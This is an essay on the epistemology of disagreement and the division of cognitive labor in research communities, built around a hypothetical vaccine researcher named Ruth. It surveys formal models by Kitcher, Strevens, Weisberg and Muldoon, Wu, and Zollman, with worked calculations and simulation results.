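# Holding Firm and the Value of Dissent in Research Communities

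## The question and the argument from the community's benefit

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what people should believe when they learn that others, equally well placed to judge, disagree with them. Philosophers of science also ask how a research community should divide its people among rival theories and methods to find the truth. The answers to these two questions can conflict, because a habit that makes each researcher more accurate might leave the community testing too few approaches. One argument for holding firm when equally able colleagues disagree starts from this worry.

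Suppose ten researchers are trying to develop a vaccine against a parasite. They could build it from a single protein on the parasite's surface or from the whole parasite in weakened form. Nine think the protein method is more likely to work. The tenth, Ruth, favors the whole-parasite method. All ten have read the same papers, trained for about as long and been right about as often, and Ruth knows this. They meet and explain their reasons, but the nine still disagree with her. What should Ruth believe about the two methods, and which should she spend the next five years on?

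### Terms for describing the case

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.7 that the whole-parasite method is the better of the two, and each of her colleagues has a credence of 0.3. None of the ten is certain, but Ruth and her colleagues still disagree in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), which counts any difference in confidence as disagreement.

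An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as you are and about as able to judge the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight factors that affect how likely a person is to answer correctly, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Peers can differ on these factors, since an advantage in one can make up for a disadvantage in another. A colleague who knows less immunology than Ruth but has spent longer with the trial data may still be her peer.

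This definition is too weak for the puzzle about disagreement. Ruth might think, before anyone has spoken, that a colleague is as likely as she is to get the answer right, yet be so sure of her own answer that she expects him to share it and would bet 95 to 5 that he had slipped if he did not. The puzzle needs a stricter kind of peer, where Ruth grants in advance that if the two of them differ, each is equally likely to be right. The encyclopedia's example is a pair of students who have kept track of the homework problems on which their answers differed. Each was right on 40 percent of those problems, and both were wrong on the remaining 20 percent. Exact peers are probably rare outside such examples, but if Ruth has no good reason to believe that either side is better placed, she seems to be in much the same position as if they were exact peers.

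Conciliation means moving one's credence toward that of a disagreeing peer, or becoming less sure, because of the disagreement. On the best-known version, the Equal Weight View, a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. If Ruth had a single colleague, at 0.3, both of them would end at 0.5. With nine such colleagues, the plain average of the ten credences is 0.34. If the ten had each started at 0.5 and then worked from entirely separate evidence, the rules of probability would require multiplying the odds, which gives (7/3) × (3/7)⁹, or about 0.001. This is much lower than the average because independent findings on the same side reinforce one another. People who have read the same papers are nowhere near that independent, so the average is the more natural figure here. Either way, Ruth leaves the meeting thinking that the protein method is the better bet.

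Steadfastness, or holding firm, means keeping one's credence unchanged on learning that a peer disagrees. A steadfast Ruth leaves the meeting with her credence still at 0.7. She may change her mind when new trial data come in, but not merely because nine colleagues read the old data differently. The philosopher David Christensen, talking to Marshall in *Disagreement*, says the dividing line is whether a person may dismiss a disagreeing peer using the same reasoning that led to the disputed opinion. Conciliationists, including Christensen, tend to say no. On this view, Ruth cannot argue that her colleagues must have blundered because the whole-parasite method is better and they deny it. She can appeal to facts outside the dispute, such as a colleague's exhaustion or his shares in a company that makes protein vaccines.

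Pursuit is spending research effort on a theory or method, whatever one believes about it. Dissent is openly defending or pursuing a view that most of one's research community rejects. Ruth pursues the whole-parasite method if she runs trials of it, and she dissents if she runs them openly or argues for the method at conferences. She can do both without being steadfast. She could conciliate down to 0.34, tell everyone so, and continue her trials because nine people are already working on the other method. Or she could stay at 0.7 and join the protein work because it has grant funding. Her steadfastness would then add nothing to the range of methods being tested.

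Choices about pursuit are also harder to put off than choices about belief. At a credence of 0.5, Ruth can suspend judgment on which method is better, but she still has to choose what to work on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who cannot decide between surgery and medication. If the doctor deliberates for days, she has in effect chosen not to operate.

### Why conciliation looks right for a single thinker

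If Ruth cares only about the accuracy of her own credence, the case for conciliation is strong. In Christensen's best-known example, five friends split a restaurant bill. One does the sum in his head and gets $43 each, while another, who has an equally good record at such sums, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become about equally confident in the two answers when he learns of the difference, and many philosophers agree. Or suppose that two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75 in the same room. It would be strange to trust the 72 just because you are holding that thermometer. The case for conciliation doesn't require that anyone has reasoned badly. Christensen asks Marshall to imagine two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records, one confident of rain tomorrow and the other confident of a dry day. An oracle tells them that both forecasts are perfectly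 rational responses to the data. Each still has reason to be less sure, since one forecast will turn out wrong and they can't tell which from their records. Ruth is in a worse position than either meteorologist, because nine forecasters with records as good as hers all disagree with her.

Some philosophers defend steadfastness by appealing to the individual thinker's own position. Peter van Inwagen has argued that a person may have an insight she cannot put into words, and so may have evidence that her peers lack. Others hold that everyone has to place a basic trust in their own faculties that they cannot extend to other people's. On a third view, which Thomas Kelly defended in 2005 and later gave up, only the original evidence matters, so if Ruth read the trial data correctly, her colleagues' misreading gives her no reason to change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points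 out that private insight and self-trust lose much of their force once a person is in the minority. It is harder to defend trusting my own hunch over nine other people's than over one other person's. The third view avoids this problem, but it also allows Ruth to keep her belief when every peer and every superior rejects it, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Someone in her position might therefore want a reason for holding firm that does not require her to be better placed than her colleagues, and the benefit to the community looks like one.

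### The argument in four premises

Consider what happens after the meeting if Ruth conciliates and then works on whatever she thinks best. All ten researchers are now on the protein method. If it fails, they will have spent years on it without learning whether the whole-parasite method would have worked. In general form, the argument for holding firm is this:

1. A community learns better when its members divide their effort among rival approaches.
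2. The division ends too early if members move toward one another's opinions.
3. Members who hold firm keep the division alive at an acceptable cost.
4. What helps the community in this way gives a member reason to hold firm in belief.

So a researcher who disagrees with her peers has, at least sometimes, a reason to keep her credence where it is.

Premise 1 concerns only what the ten researchers work on, not what they believe. Philosophers call the spread of a community's research effort over rival theories or methods the division of cognitive labor, after Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which modeled it mathematically. A director could assign seven of the researchers to one method and three to the other while all ten had the same credence, and the community would still get whatever benefit the division brings.

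Belief comes in with premise 2, which is the claim that convergence in researchers' opinions causes convergence in their effort. This presupposes that researchers mostly work on what they think most promising. If people with a credence of 0.34 in a method routinely went on testing it, their opinions could converge without any change in what the community tests. People who make this argument object only to agreement that comes "too early", before both methods have had a fair test. They accept that everyone should agree once the trials have shown which vaccine protects people, and should then use that vaccine.

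Premise 3 also treats firm belief as a cause of continued testing. Christensen, who rejects the argument's conclusion, grants in his conversation with Marshall that opinionated inquirers might be more motivated to do research. The downside in premise 3 mostly affects the research. Ruth spends years on what may be the worse method, her work uses money that could have gone to the protein trials, and the vaccine arrives later if her colleagues were right. Her own accuracy may also suffer if the nine are right and she stays at 0.7.

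Only premise 4 concerns what a researcher ought to believe. It moves from what is good for the ten to what is reasonable for Ruth, and is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the community's benefit gives a member reason to *work on* the unpopular approach. The weaker claim would give Ruth a reason to return to her trials, but not to change her credence of 0.34. Kitcher mentions both possibilities when he writes that some members may have to "pursue (or even believe) an inferior theory" for the community's sake. Other philosophers look for something in between, such as acceptance, which means treating a claim as a premise in one's reasoning and work without having to believe it.

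The argument applies to the majority as well as to Ruth, but it makes very little difference to them. If all ten averaged their credences, each of the nine would move from 0.3 to 0.34 and continue the same work. Ruth would move from 0.7 to 0.34, nine times as far as each of them, and would change methods.

### Forerunners

The ideas in this argument are older than the argument itself. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defense of dissent as a good for everyone, not only the dissenter. Those who silence an unpopular opinion lose the chance to exchange error for truth if the opinion is right, and the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from its "collision with error" if it is wrong. Mill was arguing against censorship, and he did not recommend that dissenters ignore their critics. He thought a person earns the right to trust her own judgment by listening to everything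 that others can say against it. He cites the Catholic Church, which declared no one a saint before hearing a devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against the candidate whether or not he believed the case. Christensen, speaking to Marshall, agrees with Mill that serious engagement with opponents exposes mistakes. But he thinks Mill missed that when both sides have listened carefully and still disagree, Ruth's failure to persuade the nine counts as heavily as their failure to persuade her.

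Mill gave reasons for wanting disagreement. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), explained how it can arise among scientists who are all reasoning properly. He named five standards that scientists share for judging a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These standards are imprecise and can conflict. In the eighteenth century, chemists had to choose between explaining combustion by oxygen and explaining it by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of the substances in a reaction, but it could not explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, as the phlogiston theory could. Chemists could differ over which success mattered more without breaking any shared standard. Pirozelli (2019), in *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*,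 traces such differences to training. Students learn the standards from simplified textbook cases with an obvious winner, and later have to extend them to open questions, guided only by their own experience.

Kuhn also gives an example of what a community can gain when someone backs a theory before the evidence favors it. Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn writes that if Kepler or someone else had not found other reasons to prefer it, nobody would have made those improvements.

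Paul Feyerabend recommended this sort of persistence in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). Under his "principle of tenacity", a scientist should pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even when it runs into considerable difficulties. He thought this reasonable because theories can improve until they explain facts that once counted against them, and because experimental results are unreliable. For example, when the physicist D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, a test of whether the earth's motion affects the speed of light, he got anomalous results that took other physicists about twenty-five years to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he also urged scientists, in papers of 1967 and 1968, to construct and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to have the best chance of exposing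 the faults in existing ones.

Feyerabend sets no limit on the number of rival theories and does not say how many researchers should work on each. Kitcher, who credits Kuhn with posing the underlying problem, set out to calculate the best way for a community to divide a fixed number of researchers among rival theories.

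## The division of cognitive labor

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory, and by 1804 the field had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines a simplified version of the change. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Antoine Lavoisier's rival chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. The chemists are all rational, so they all switch theories as soon as they hear the result.

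No chemist in this story makes a mistake, but Kitcher thinks the community is badly run. A ruler who could assign chemists to theories would want people working on both while the evidence was so evenly balanced, and would even prefer some chemists to be less clear-headed about which theory was better supported. A few real chemists did hold out. Kitcher accepts Kuhn's view that Joseph Priestley probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, but he thinks it was not a bad thing for chemistry that somebody gave the theory every chance.

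Kitcher compares two distributions of researchers: the one that results when each researcher takes up the approach the evidence best supports, and the one that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal. When the second does better than the first, there is a gap between individual and collective rationality, which Kitcher calls a CO-IR discrepancy (for "community optimum" and "individually rational"). Premise 1 of the argument for holding firm is true in a given case if the community's best distribution has people on more than one approach. How often that happens, and how much the community gains from it, depends on the numbers.

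### Calculating the best split

Kitcher does most of his calculations for rival methods because the algebra for rival theories is harder. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either X-ray photographs or guesswork with toy models. The same mathematics applies to Ruth and her nine colleagues, who can develop their vaccine from a single protein or from the whole parasite.

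Suppose n of N researchers use the protein method, which has a p1(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success. The other N − n use the whole-parasite method, which has a p2(1 − e^(−k(N−n))) chance. p1 and p2 are the chances the methods would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly those chances rise as researchers are added. Each researcher who joins a method adds less than the one before. With p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.3 and k = 0.2, the first person on the protein method gives it a 9 percent chance of success, but the tenth adds only 1.5 percentage points. That tenth person could add 5.4 points by being the first to work on the whole-parasite method, even though everyone agrees it is the weaker method.

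Kitcher assumes that both methods cannot succeed, so the community's chance of getting a vaccine is simply the sum of the two chances. Moving people to the whole-parasite method raises this sum until the chance gained there equals the chance lost on the protein method. That happens when

p1 e^(−kn) = p2 e^(−k(N−n)).

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the best number to have on the protein method:

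n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k.

Dividing the community helps only if ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN. Otherwise, everyone should use the protein method. Division is therefore more likely to help when there are many researchers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when their prospects are close.

For the ten vaccine researchers the formula gives 6.3, so the best split in whole people is six on the protein method and four on the whole-parasite method. The community's chance of success is then about 0.51, compared with 0.43 if all ten use the protein method. If the methods respond much more slowly to added researchers, with k = 0.05, then kN is 0.5, which is less than ln p1 − ln p2 (about 0.511), so all ten should use the protein method. Ten people are then too few for diminishing returns to outweigh that method's advantage, and each of them does more good there.

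Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. He says that he does so only to simplify the algebra and that dropping the assumption leads to qualitatively similar conclusions. This is right, but dropping it makes the benefit of dividing labor smaller. Two vaccines against one parasite could both work. If the methods succeed independently, the best split becomes seven and three, which gives a 0.46 chance of at least one vaccine, while the chance with all ten on the protein method stays at 0.43. The gain falls from eight percentage points to three because some of the whole-parasite method's successes now come in cases where the protein method would have worked anyway. It would fall further if the two methods tended to fail for the same reasons. A rival approach is therefore most useful to a community when it is likely to work in the cases where the favorite does not.

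Kitcher also returns to rival theories, with a simpler calculation. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities that each of two theories is true, adding up to 1. If everyone works on the first, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so it can expect (q1 − q2)u1. If the community instead gives both theories a fair test, the true one overcomes its current difficulties with probability p. That settles the dispute and is worth a smaller amount, u2. Otherwise the dispute continues and nothing is gained or lost. Dividing is therefore better when

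p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1.

In the phlogiston story, the right-hand side is only 0.02 × u1, so dividing is better on almost any assumptions. The choice is closer when opinion is less balanced. Suppose that Ruth and her colleagues were choosing between two theories, that their average credences of 0.66 and 0.34 were the right ones, and that settling the dispute was worth half of u1. Dividing would then be better only if a true theory had more than a 64 percent chance of overcoming its difficulties. Kitcher also assumes that only a true theory ever overcomes all its difficulties, which he admits is very optimistic. If a clever enough defender can rescue a false theory, a divided community may end up with the wrong answer or with none.

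Premise 1 therefore holds under fairly ordinary conditions, but not always, and the benefit can be small. The calculations also involve no disagreement, since all ten researchers accept the same values of p1 and p2.

### Prizes in place of conviction

Kitcher first shows that a simple concern for the truth would not lead four people to work on a method that they all consider worse. Researchers who choose the method with the better prospects will all choose the protein method. Those who want to be on the team that finds the answer, and can see what everyone else is doing, have even more reason to choose it, since a bigger team is more likely to succeed. A researcher who cared above all about the community's success would switch to the other method, but Kitcher calls this an altruistic ideal and doubts that real scientists live up to it.

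They may not have to. Kitcher imagines a second community whose members care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has the same chance of winning, so a researcher's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With the same numbers as before, ten people on the protein method have a 4.3 percent chance each. Someone who leaves to work alone on the whole-parasite method has a 5.4 percent chance. A second person gains by following, with 4.9 percent instead of 4.6. A third would get only 4.5 percent by moving and has 5.0 percent by staying, so eight people remain on the protein method and two work on the whole parasite. On Kitcher's assumption that at most one method can succeed, the community's chance is 0.50, nearly as good as the 0.51 from the best split. The two who moved did so because the protein method was crowded,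 though they still think it is the better method.

This works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people to make much progress, which Kitcher thinks may be more realistic. Suppose four researchers are enough to realize the full prospects of either method, but one person alone achieves only about 16 percent of them. The first of the ten to leave the protein method would then have a 4.7 percent chance of the prize, compared with 5 percent for staying, so nobody leaves. The community's chance of success remains at 50 percent, when a split of six and four would raise it to 80 percent. If two people left together, each would have a 7.5 percent chance, and others would then gain by following until the split was six and four. Kitcher suggests that laboratories can solve this problem, since a director who changes methods takes the graduate students along. A solitary dissenter like Ruth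 may also add very little to the community's chances if she holds firm and works alone on a method that needs four people.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule looks unfair to a team that does equally good work but finishes a week late. Strevens explains it as a way of allocating researchers among programs to benefit society as much as possible. He thinks it especially well suited to discoveries that are worth little when made a second time. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, compares it with a scheme that rewards every program according to its expected usefulness. Researchers would spread out under either scheme, but the priority rule draws more of them to the stronger programs, since someone on a weak program may succeed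 and still lose the race. This shifts the allocation in the right direction when two methods can both succeed and the second success is worth nothing. In the vaccine example, the best split under those conditions was seven and three instead of six and four.

The priority rule has drawbacks that these calculations leave out. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. Romero objects that the rule rewards whoever publishes first, whether or not anyone can repeat the result. A large psychology project replicated only about 39 percent of the published findings it tested. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 11 percent. The papers whose results it couldn't repeat had been cited about as often as the others. When so many results fail to replicate, a research community needs people to check old answers as well as look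 for new ones, but the priority rule gives them little reason to check.

Credit may also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that prestige comes from individuals, who credit whoever they happen to have heard of, and not from a committee of all scientists. For example, social scientists speak of the "Schelling model" of segregation, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations, prestige tends to go to well-connected scientists at the expense of marginalized groups, which can push the division of labor away from the best one. If Ruth expects a better-known colleague to get the credit for her vaccine, the prize gives her much less reason to leave the crowd.

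### What researchers would have to know

A prize-seeker in Kitcher's model has to know how many people are working on each method and how that number affects the chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that real scientists rarely know either, and that the model's good results disappear without this knowledge.

Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects. The projects had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Each researcher earned a reward for adding to a project's chance of success. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, most worked on the harder project, as they should have. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each researcher see only the choices of those within a certain distance. When researchers could see fewer than about 185 of the 500,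 most chose the easier project. When they could see fewer than about 60, nobody worked on the harder one. Each researcher saw only a few people on the easier project and concluded that it still needed help.

These researchers behave as if the colleagues they can't see did not exist, whereas a real scientist would treat the visible colleagues as a sample. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that it would be a bad sample, because people mostly talk to others who work on similar things, and that few scientists know the size of their whole field. Kitcher anticipated part of this objection in 1990. He thought that scientists have an ordinary sense of when a method has too many or too few people, and that his probabilities are an idealized version of it. His answer seems good enough for a community of ten like Ruth's, but it is much less convincing for a field of thousands. Muldoon and Weisberg agree that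 researchers in some small fields, such as those who raced to find the structure of DNA, knew what their rivals were doing.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that projects have chances of success that scientists could know. Chemistry based on phlogiston was never going to find the real principles of chemical reactions, so its objective chance was zero, whatever people thought in 1787. A figure such as 0.3 can only be a bet, and scientists will bet differently. To test how much this matters, they gave the researchers in their model varying opinions about how easy each project was, with the average opinion correct. This did surprisingly little damage. Even when the typical error was as large as the true value for one of the projects, only 7 percent of the 500 researchers ended up on the wrong one. That share rose to nearly 12 percent when the gap in difficulty was greater.

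The two problems also partly offset each other. When researchers could see very few others, variation in their opinions improved the split, because some of them overestimated the harder project and so worked on it. Muldoon and Weisberg do not make much of this result, but it is one of the more interesting ones in the simulation for the argument for holding firm. If researchers don't know what their colleagues are working on, differences of opinion can keep people on a project that calculation would have led them to abandon. Conciliation could then do harm by removing those differences, as premise 2 requires. But better information about who is working on what would have solved the problem more directly.

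### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher and Strevens both start with a fixed list of projects, all aimed at the same answer, but much research is not like this. Psychologists who study how children play pretend, for instance, can vary the age of the children, the props, the statistical methods and the background theory, and one group's discovery does not end the work of the others. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) compares this sort of research to foraging, and *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) presents a model of such research.

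The model is a grid of 10,201 squares whose edges join up, so a researcher who leaves on one side comes back on the other. Each square is a specific approach to a research topic, and its height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, except for two hills. The researchers start at random on the flat part and learn about the landscape only by moving and from what others nearby have left behind, much as real scientists leave publications.

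Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find rising ground. "Followers" check the eight neighboring squares for one that somebody has already visited and that is better than their own, and move there if they find one. "Mavericks" prefer neighboring squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if the ground gets worse.

| Rule | Runs in which ten researchers found both peaks | Share of the hills visited by 400 researchers |
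|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95 of 100 | 0.24 after 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0 of 100 | 0.17 after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99 of 100 | 0.90 after 200 rounds |

Ten mavericks took an average of 80 rounds to find both peaks, while ten controls took 6,075 in the runs where they succeeded. Followers mostly went around in circles on the flat part of the grid, or got stuck behind one another partway up a hill. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills visited from 0.17 to 0.28. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks make discoveries themselves and also lead followers to better parts of the grid, and that the best community has a few mavericks and many followers.

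That conclusion goes well beyond the results. Ten mavericks on their own visit 0.12 of the hills, so the 0.11 they add to a community of 400 followers is no more than they could have managed alone. If mavericks do so much better than followers, it is also unclear why a community should have any followers. Weisberg and Muldoon answer that being a maverick takes more resources, because a follower can borrow other people's techniques and equipment. This is plausible, but in their model every move takes the same time and uses no resources.

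The followers also did not behave as Weisberg and Muldoon described. Under the stated rule, a follower who finds no better square among those already visited should move to an unvisited one. A follower alone on flat ground should therefore keep exploring, but in the simulations such followers retraced their own trails. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusions, that seeking out new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the model had not shown any benefit from mixing strategies.

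Johanna Thoma was more sympathetic to the idea of a mixed community. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015), she pointed out that Weisberg and Muldoon's model actually favors a community made up only of explorers, which she attributed to implausible assumptions about how scientists choose their work. In her own landscape model, a community does benefit from having some people who look for new areas and others who work through the areas already found. So there is still a case for mixing strategies, but the dramatic numbers from Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model are not good evidence for it.

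In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, mavericks differ from followers in where they look next. All the researchers agree about how valuable an approach is once they have seen it, so a maverick is not someone who holds firm.

### Copying a better approach instead of the best one

Researchers can also preserve variety while constantly learning from each other. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, simulated communities of 100 researchers on a far more complicated landscape. Each approach is a string of twenty choices with two options each, so more than a million approaches are possible. How well one choice works depends on several of the others, so the landscape has many peaks of different heights. In most rounds, a researcher changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it helps. Every few rounds, the researchers look at their contacts' approaches and may copy one.

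Wu compared two communities with different rules for copying. In one, everybody copied the best approach among their contacts. In the other, everybody copied a randomly chosen contact who was doing better than they were. Nobody had to accept a worse approach under either rule. The first community did better early on and agreed sooner, but the second ended up with better approaches.

Suppose three vaccine teams have prototypes that protect 40, 50 and 55 percent of people. With small improvements, the 55 percent vaccine could reach 60 percent and the 50 percent vaccine could reach 80. If all the teams copy the current leader, they will stop at 60. If the team at 40 percent picks at random between the other two vaccines, and the team at 50 percent has some time to work on its own before it checks the others' results again, one of them may well reach 80 percent.

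Wu's result held for every combination of settings in which researchers copied every second round or less often. It was less reliable when they copied in every round, because a group then had little time to improve a promising approach before its members left for another one. Copying at random had the greatest advantage when each researcher had many contacts, because having more contacts left people who copied the best with noticeably worse approaches, while those who copied at random did about as well as before.

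Wu's researchers give up their own approach whenever they copy a contact who is doing better, and they never insist that an approach is better than it looks. This counts against the idea that only firm believers can keep a community from agreeing too early. But their strategy does require some self-restraint. When Wu mixed the two kinds of researchers in one community, those who copied the best benefited from the others' exploration, getting better results early on and eventually reaching the same approach as everyone else. A researcher who cares only about her own results therefore has a reason to copy the best and let her colleagues experiment. Wu suggests that funders could set money aside for exploratory work, and that some scientists may be happy to try unusual ideas for fun.

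### When researchers judge results differently

In all of these models, researchers who have seen the same result agree on how good it is. Kuhn thought that real scientists often disagree, because they give different weights to standards such as accuracy and scope. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, added this variety in standards to the type of landscape that Wu had used. In what they call evaluative diversity, scientists judge the same approaches by different but equally legitimate standards. In early research on photosynthesis, one of their examples, Justus von Liebig wanted a model that would help farmers to grow more, while Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. Other scientists later borrowed parts of earlier models for their own purposes.

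In the simulations, each researcher scored approaches by a personal standard. Michelini and Osorio varied how often these standards differed, and measured a community's success by how satisfied its members were, on average, with the approaches they ended up using. Communities with mixed standards explored more approaches and were much less likely to settle on a single one. Moderately diverse communities, where researchers disagreed about roughly 30 percent of the items they had to score, could outperform uniform ones, though the uniform communities were ahead for the first 30 or 40 steps.

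This benefit required everyone to be in contact with everyone else and to report the approaches they had tried and rejected as well as those they had adopted. An approach that is useless to one researcher may be useful to another, but only if the person who finds it reports it. Michelini and Osorio note that scientists seldom get credit for reporting failures, so the reporting condition will often not hold.

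The result also depends on how Michelini and Osorio define success. When they picked one researcher's standard at random and treated it as the only correct one, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and they did worse as diversity increased. This limits what the model can show about peer disagreement. If Ruth prefers the whole-parasite method because she wants a vaccine that is cheap to make, and her colleagues care most about how many people it protects, both standards may be legitimate and the community may gain from having both. But in the original case, they disagree about which method is more likely to produce a vaccine that works. That question has a right answer, and for questions of that kind Michelini and Osorio found no benefit from different standards.

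The landscape models also make learning much easier than it is in a laboratory, because a researcher who tries an approach immediately finds out exactly how good it is. In practice, a small vaccine trial can easily make the better method look worse, and if everyone then abandons that method, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Philosophers study this danger with bandit models, in which researchers learn about a method only by trying it and may get misleading results by chance.

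## Transient diversity

A gambler can play either of two slot machines and doesn't know how often each pays out. If he keeps playing the one that has done better so far, he learns nothing more about the other. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In a bandit model of science, the machines stand for rival research methods. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced a version with a network of learners in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

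### Choosing, testing and sharing

In Zollman's 2007 version, everyone knows that method A succeeds half of the time. Method B is new and succeeds at a rate of either 0.501 or 0.499. For Ruth's group, A could be the protein method and B the whole-parasite method. Each researcher starts with a random credence that B is the better of the two, and then they all repeat four steps:

1. Each researcher picks the method she thinks is better, which is B if her credence is above 0.5.
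2. She tries that method 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. She sees the results of the colleagues she has links to, and they see hers.
4. She updates her credence on all of these results using Bayes' rule.

Everyone already knows A's success rate, so trials of A provide no new information. If every credence falls below 0.5, nobody tries B again and the community stays with A permanently. B's true rate in the simulations is always 0.501, so settling on A is a mistake. This mistake is called premature convergence, which means agreeing on an inferior approach before anyone has properly tested its rivals.

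Step 1 assumes that researchers work on whatever they think is best, as does premise 2 of the argument for holding firm. The bandit model therefore cannot show that convergence in opinion causes convergence in effort. Zollman defends the assumption partly by arguing that science rewards current success. He also points out that a researcher who is curious about the less promising method would rather let a colleague spend time on it, and if everyone waits for someone else, nobody tries it. Kitcher's prize-seekers behaved differently, moving to a weaker method because it was less crowded.

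### What one bad round does

Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.52 in B tries it 1,000 times and gets 480 successes. Even when B's true rate is 0.501, about one round in ten goes this badly or worse. Each success multiplies her odds on B by 0.501/0.499 and each failure multiplies them by 0.499/0.501. The whole round therefore multiplies them by

(0.501/0.499)^(480 − 520) ≈ 0.852.

Her credence falls from 0.52 to 0.48 (odds from about 1.083 to 0.923), so she stops testing B. A colleague who started at 0.9 and saw the same results would drop only to about 0.885 (odds from 9 to 7.67), so he continues with B. If his later results are good, they may lead her to test B again.

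Both researchers followed Bayes' rule, and the evidence changed their odds by the same factor. The second researcher was further from the point at which he would give up.

The size of this protection follows from a property of Bayes' rule. If B is better, the odds against it, averaged over all the ways the trials could turn out, stay at their starting value, which is (1 − c)/c for a researcher who starts at credence c. She gives up when the odds against B reach 1. Because the average is (1 − c)/c, this can happen in at most that fraction of cases. The table applies the rule to a researcher who sees only her own results. The last column shows how long she would take to abandon B if it were the worse method.

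| Starting credence in B | Credence after 480 successes in 1,000 | Highest possible chance of ever giving up B, if B is better | Average number of rounds before giving up B, if B is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 92% | about 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 43% | about 115 |
| 0.9 | 0.885 | 11% | about 285 |

Confidence makes a researcher much less likely to drop a good method after bad luck, but it also makes her persist much longer with a bad one. The 2007 simulations show only the benefit, because B is never the worse method in them. The last column shows part of the downside that is acceptable under premise 3.

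### Who sees the results

Zollman was mainly interested in how widely the researchers share their results. He compared three networks, which *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) also describes. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each is linked to two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle with one extra researcher who is linked to all the others. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. Ruth and her nine colleagues, who meet and discuss all their data, form a complete network.

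Zollman simulated these networks with three to ten researchers, as well as every possible network of six. Communities with more links, where members saw more of one another's results, agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong method. The cycle was the most accurate, followed by the wheel and then the complete network.

The reason is easiest to see in the complete network. Everyone there updates on the same results, so the most confident believer in B at the start remains the most confident throughout. The community abandons B only when the shared record is bad enough to bring that person below 0.5. If N researchers start with random credences between 0 and 1, and m is the highest of them, the average of (1 − m)/m is

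N × (1/(N − 1) − 1/N) = 1/(N − 1).

A complete network of ten researchers should therefore give up the better method in at most about 11 percent of runs, because the member who starts out most convinced has a confidence of about 0.91 on average.

In a cycle, only the researcher who had a bad round and her two neighbors see its results. Researchers in different parts of the cycle see different results, so some may still be testing B after others have dropped it, and their data can gradually persuade the others to return to it. But good results also spread slowly. Zollman describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The features that stop a community from settling on the wrong method also delay its agreement on the right one.

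### Stubborn starting beliefs

In 2010 Zollman published a more general version in which the researchers have to estimate the success rates of both methods. A researcher begins with two numbers for each method, α and β, which work like counts of imagined past successes and failures. Her estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n real trials, it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n).

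In this version, a lone researcher can easily get stuck. Suppose her starting estimates are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, while the true rates are 0.8 and 0.75. She tries B, gets about the results she expected, and never finds out that A is better.

The larger α and β are, the less new results change her estimate. If she starts with four imagined successes and four imagined failures and then sees 8 successes in 12 trials, her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If she starts with 50 of each, it rises only to 0.52.

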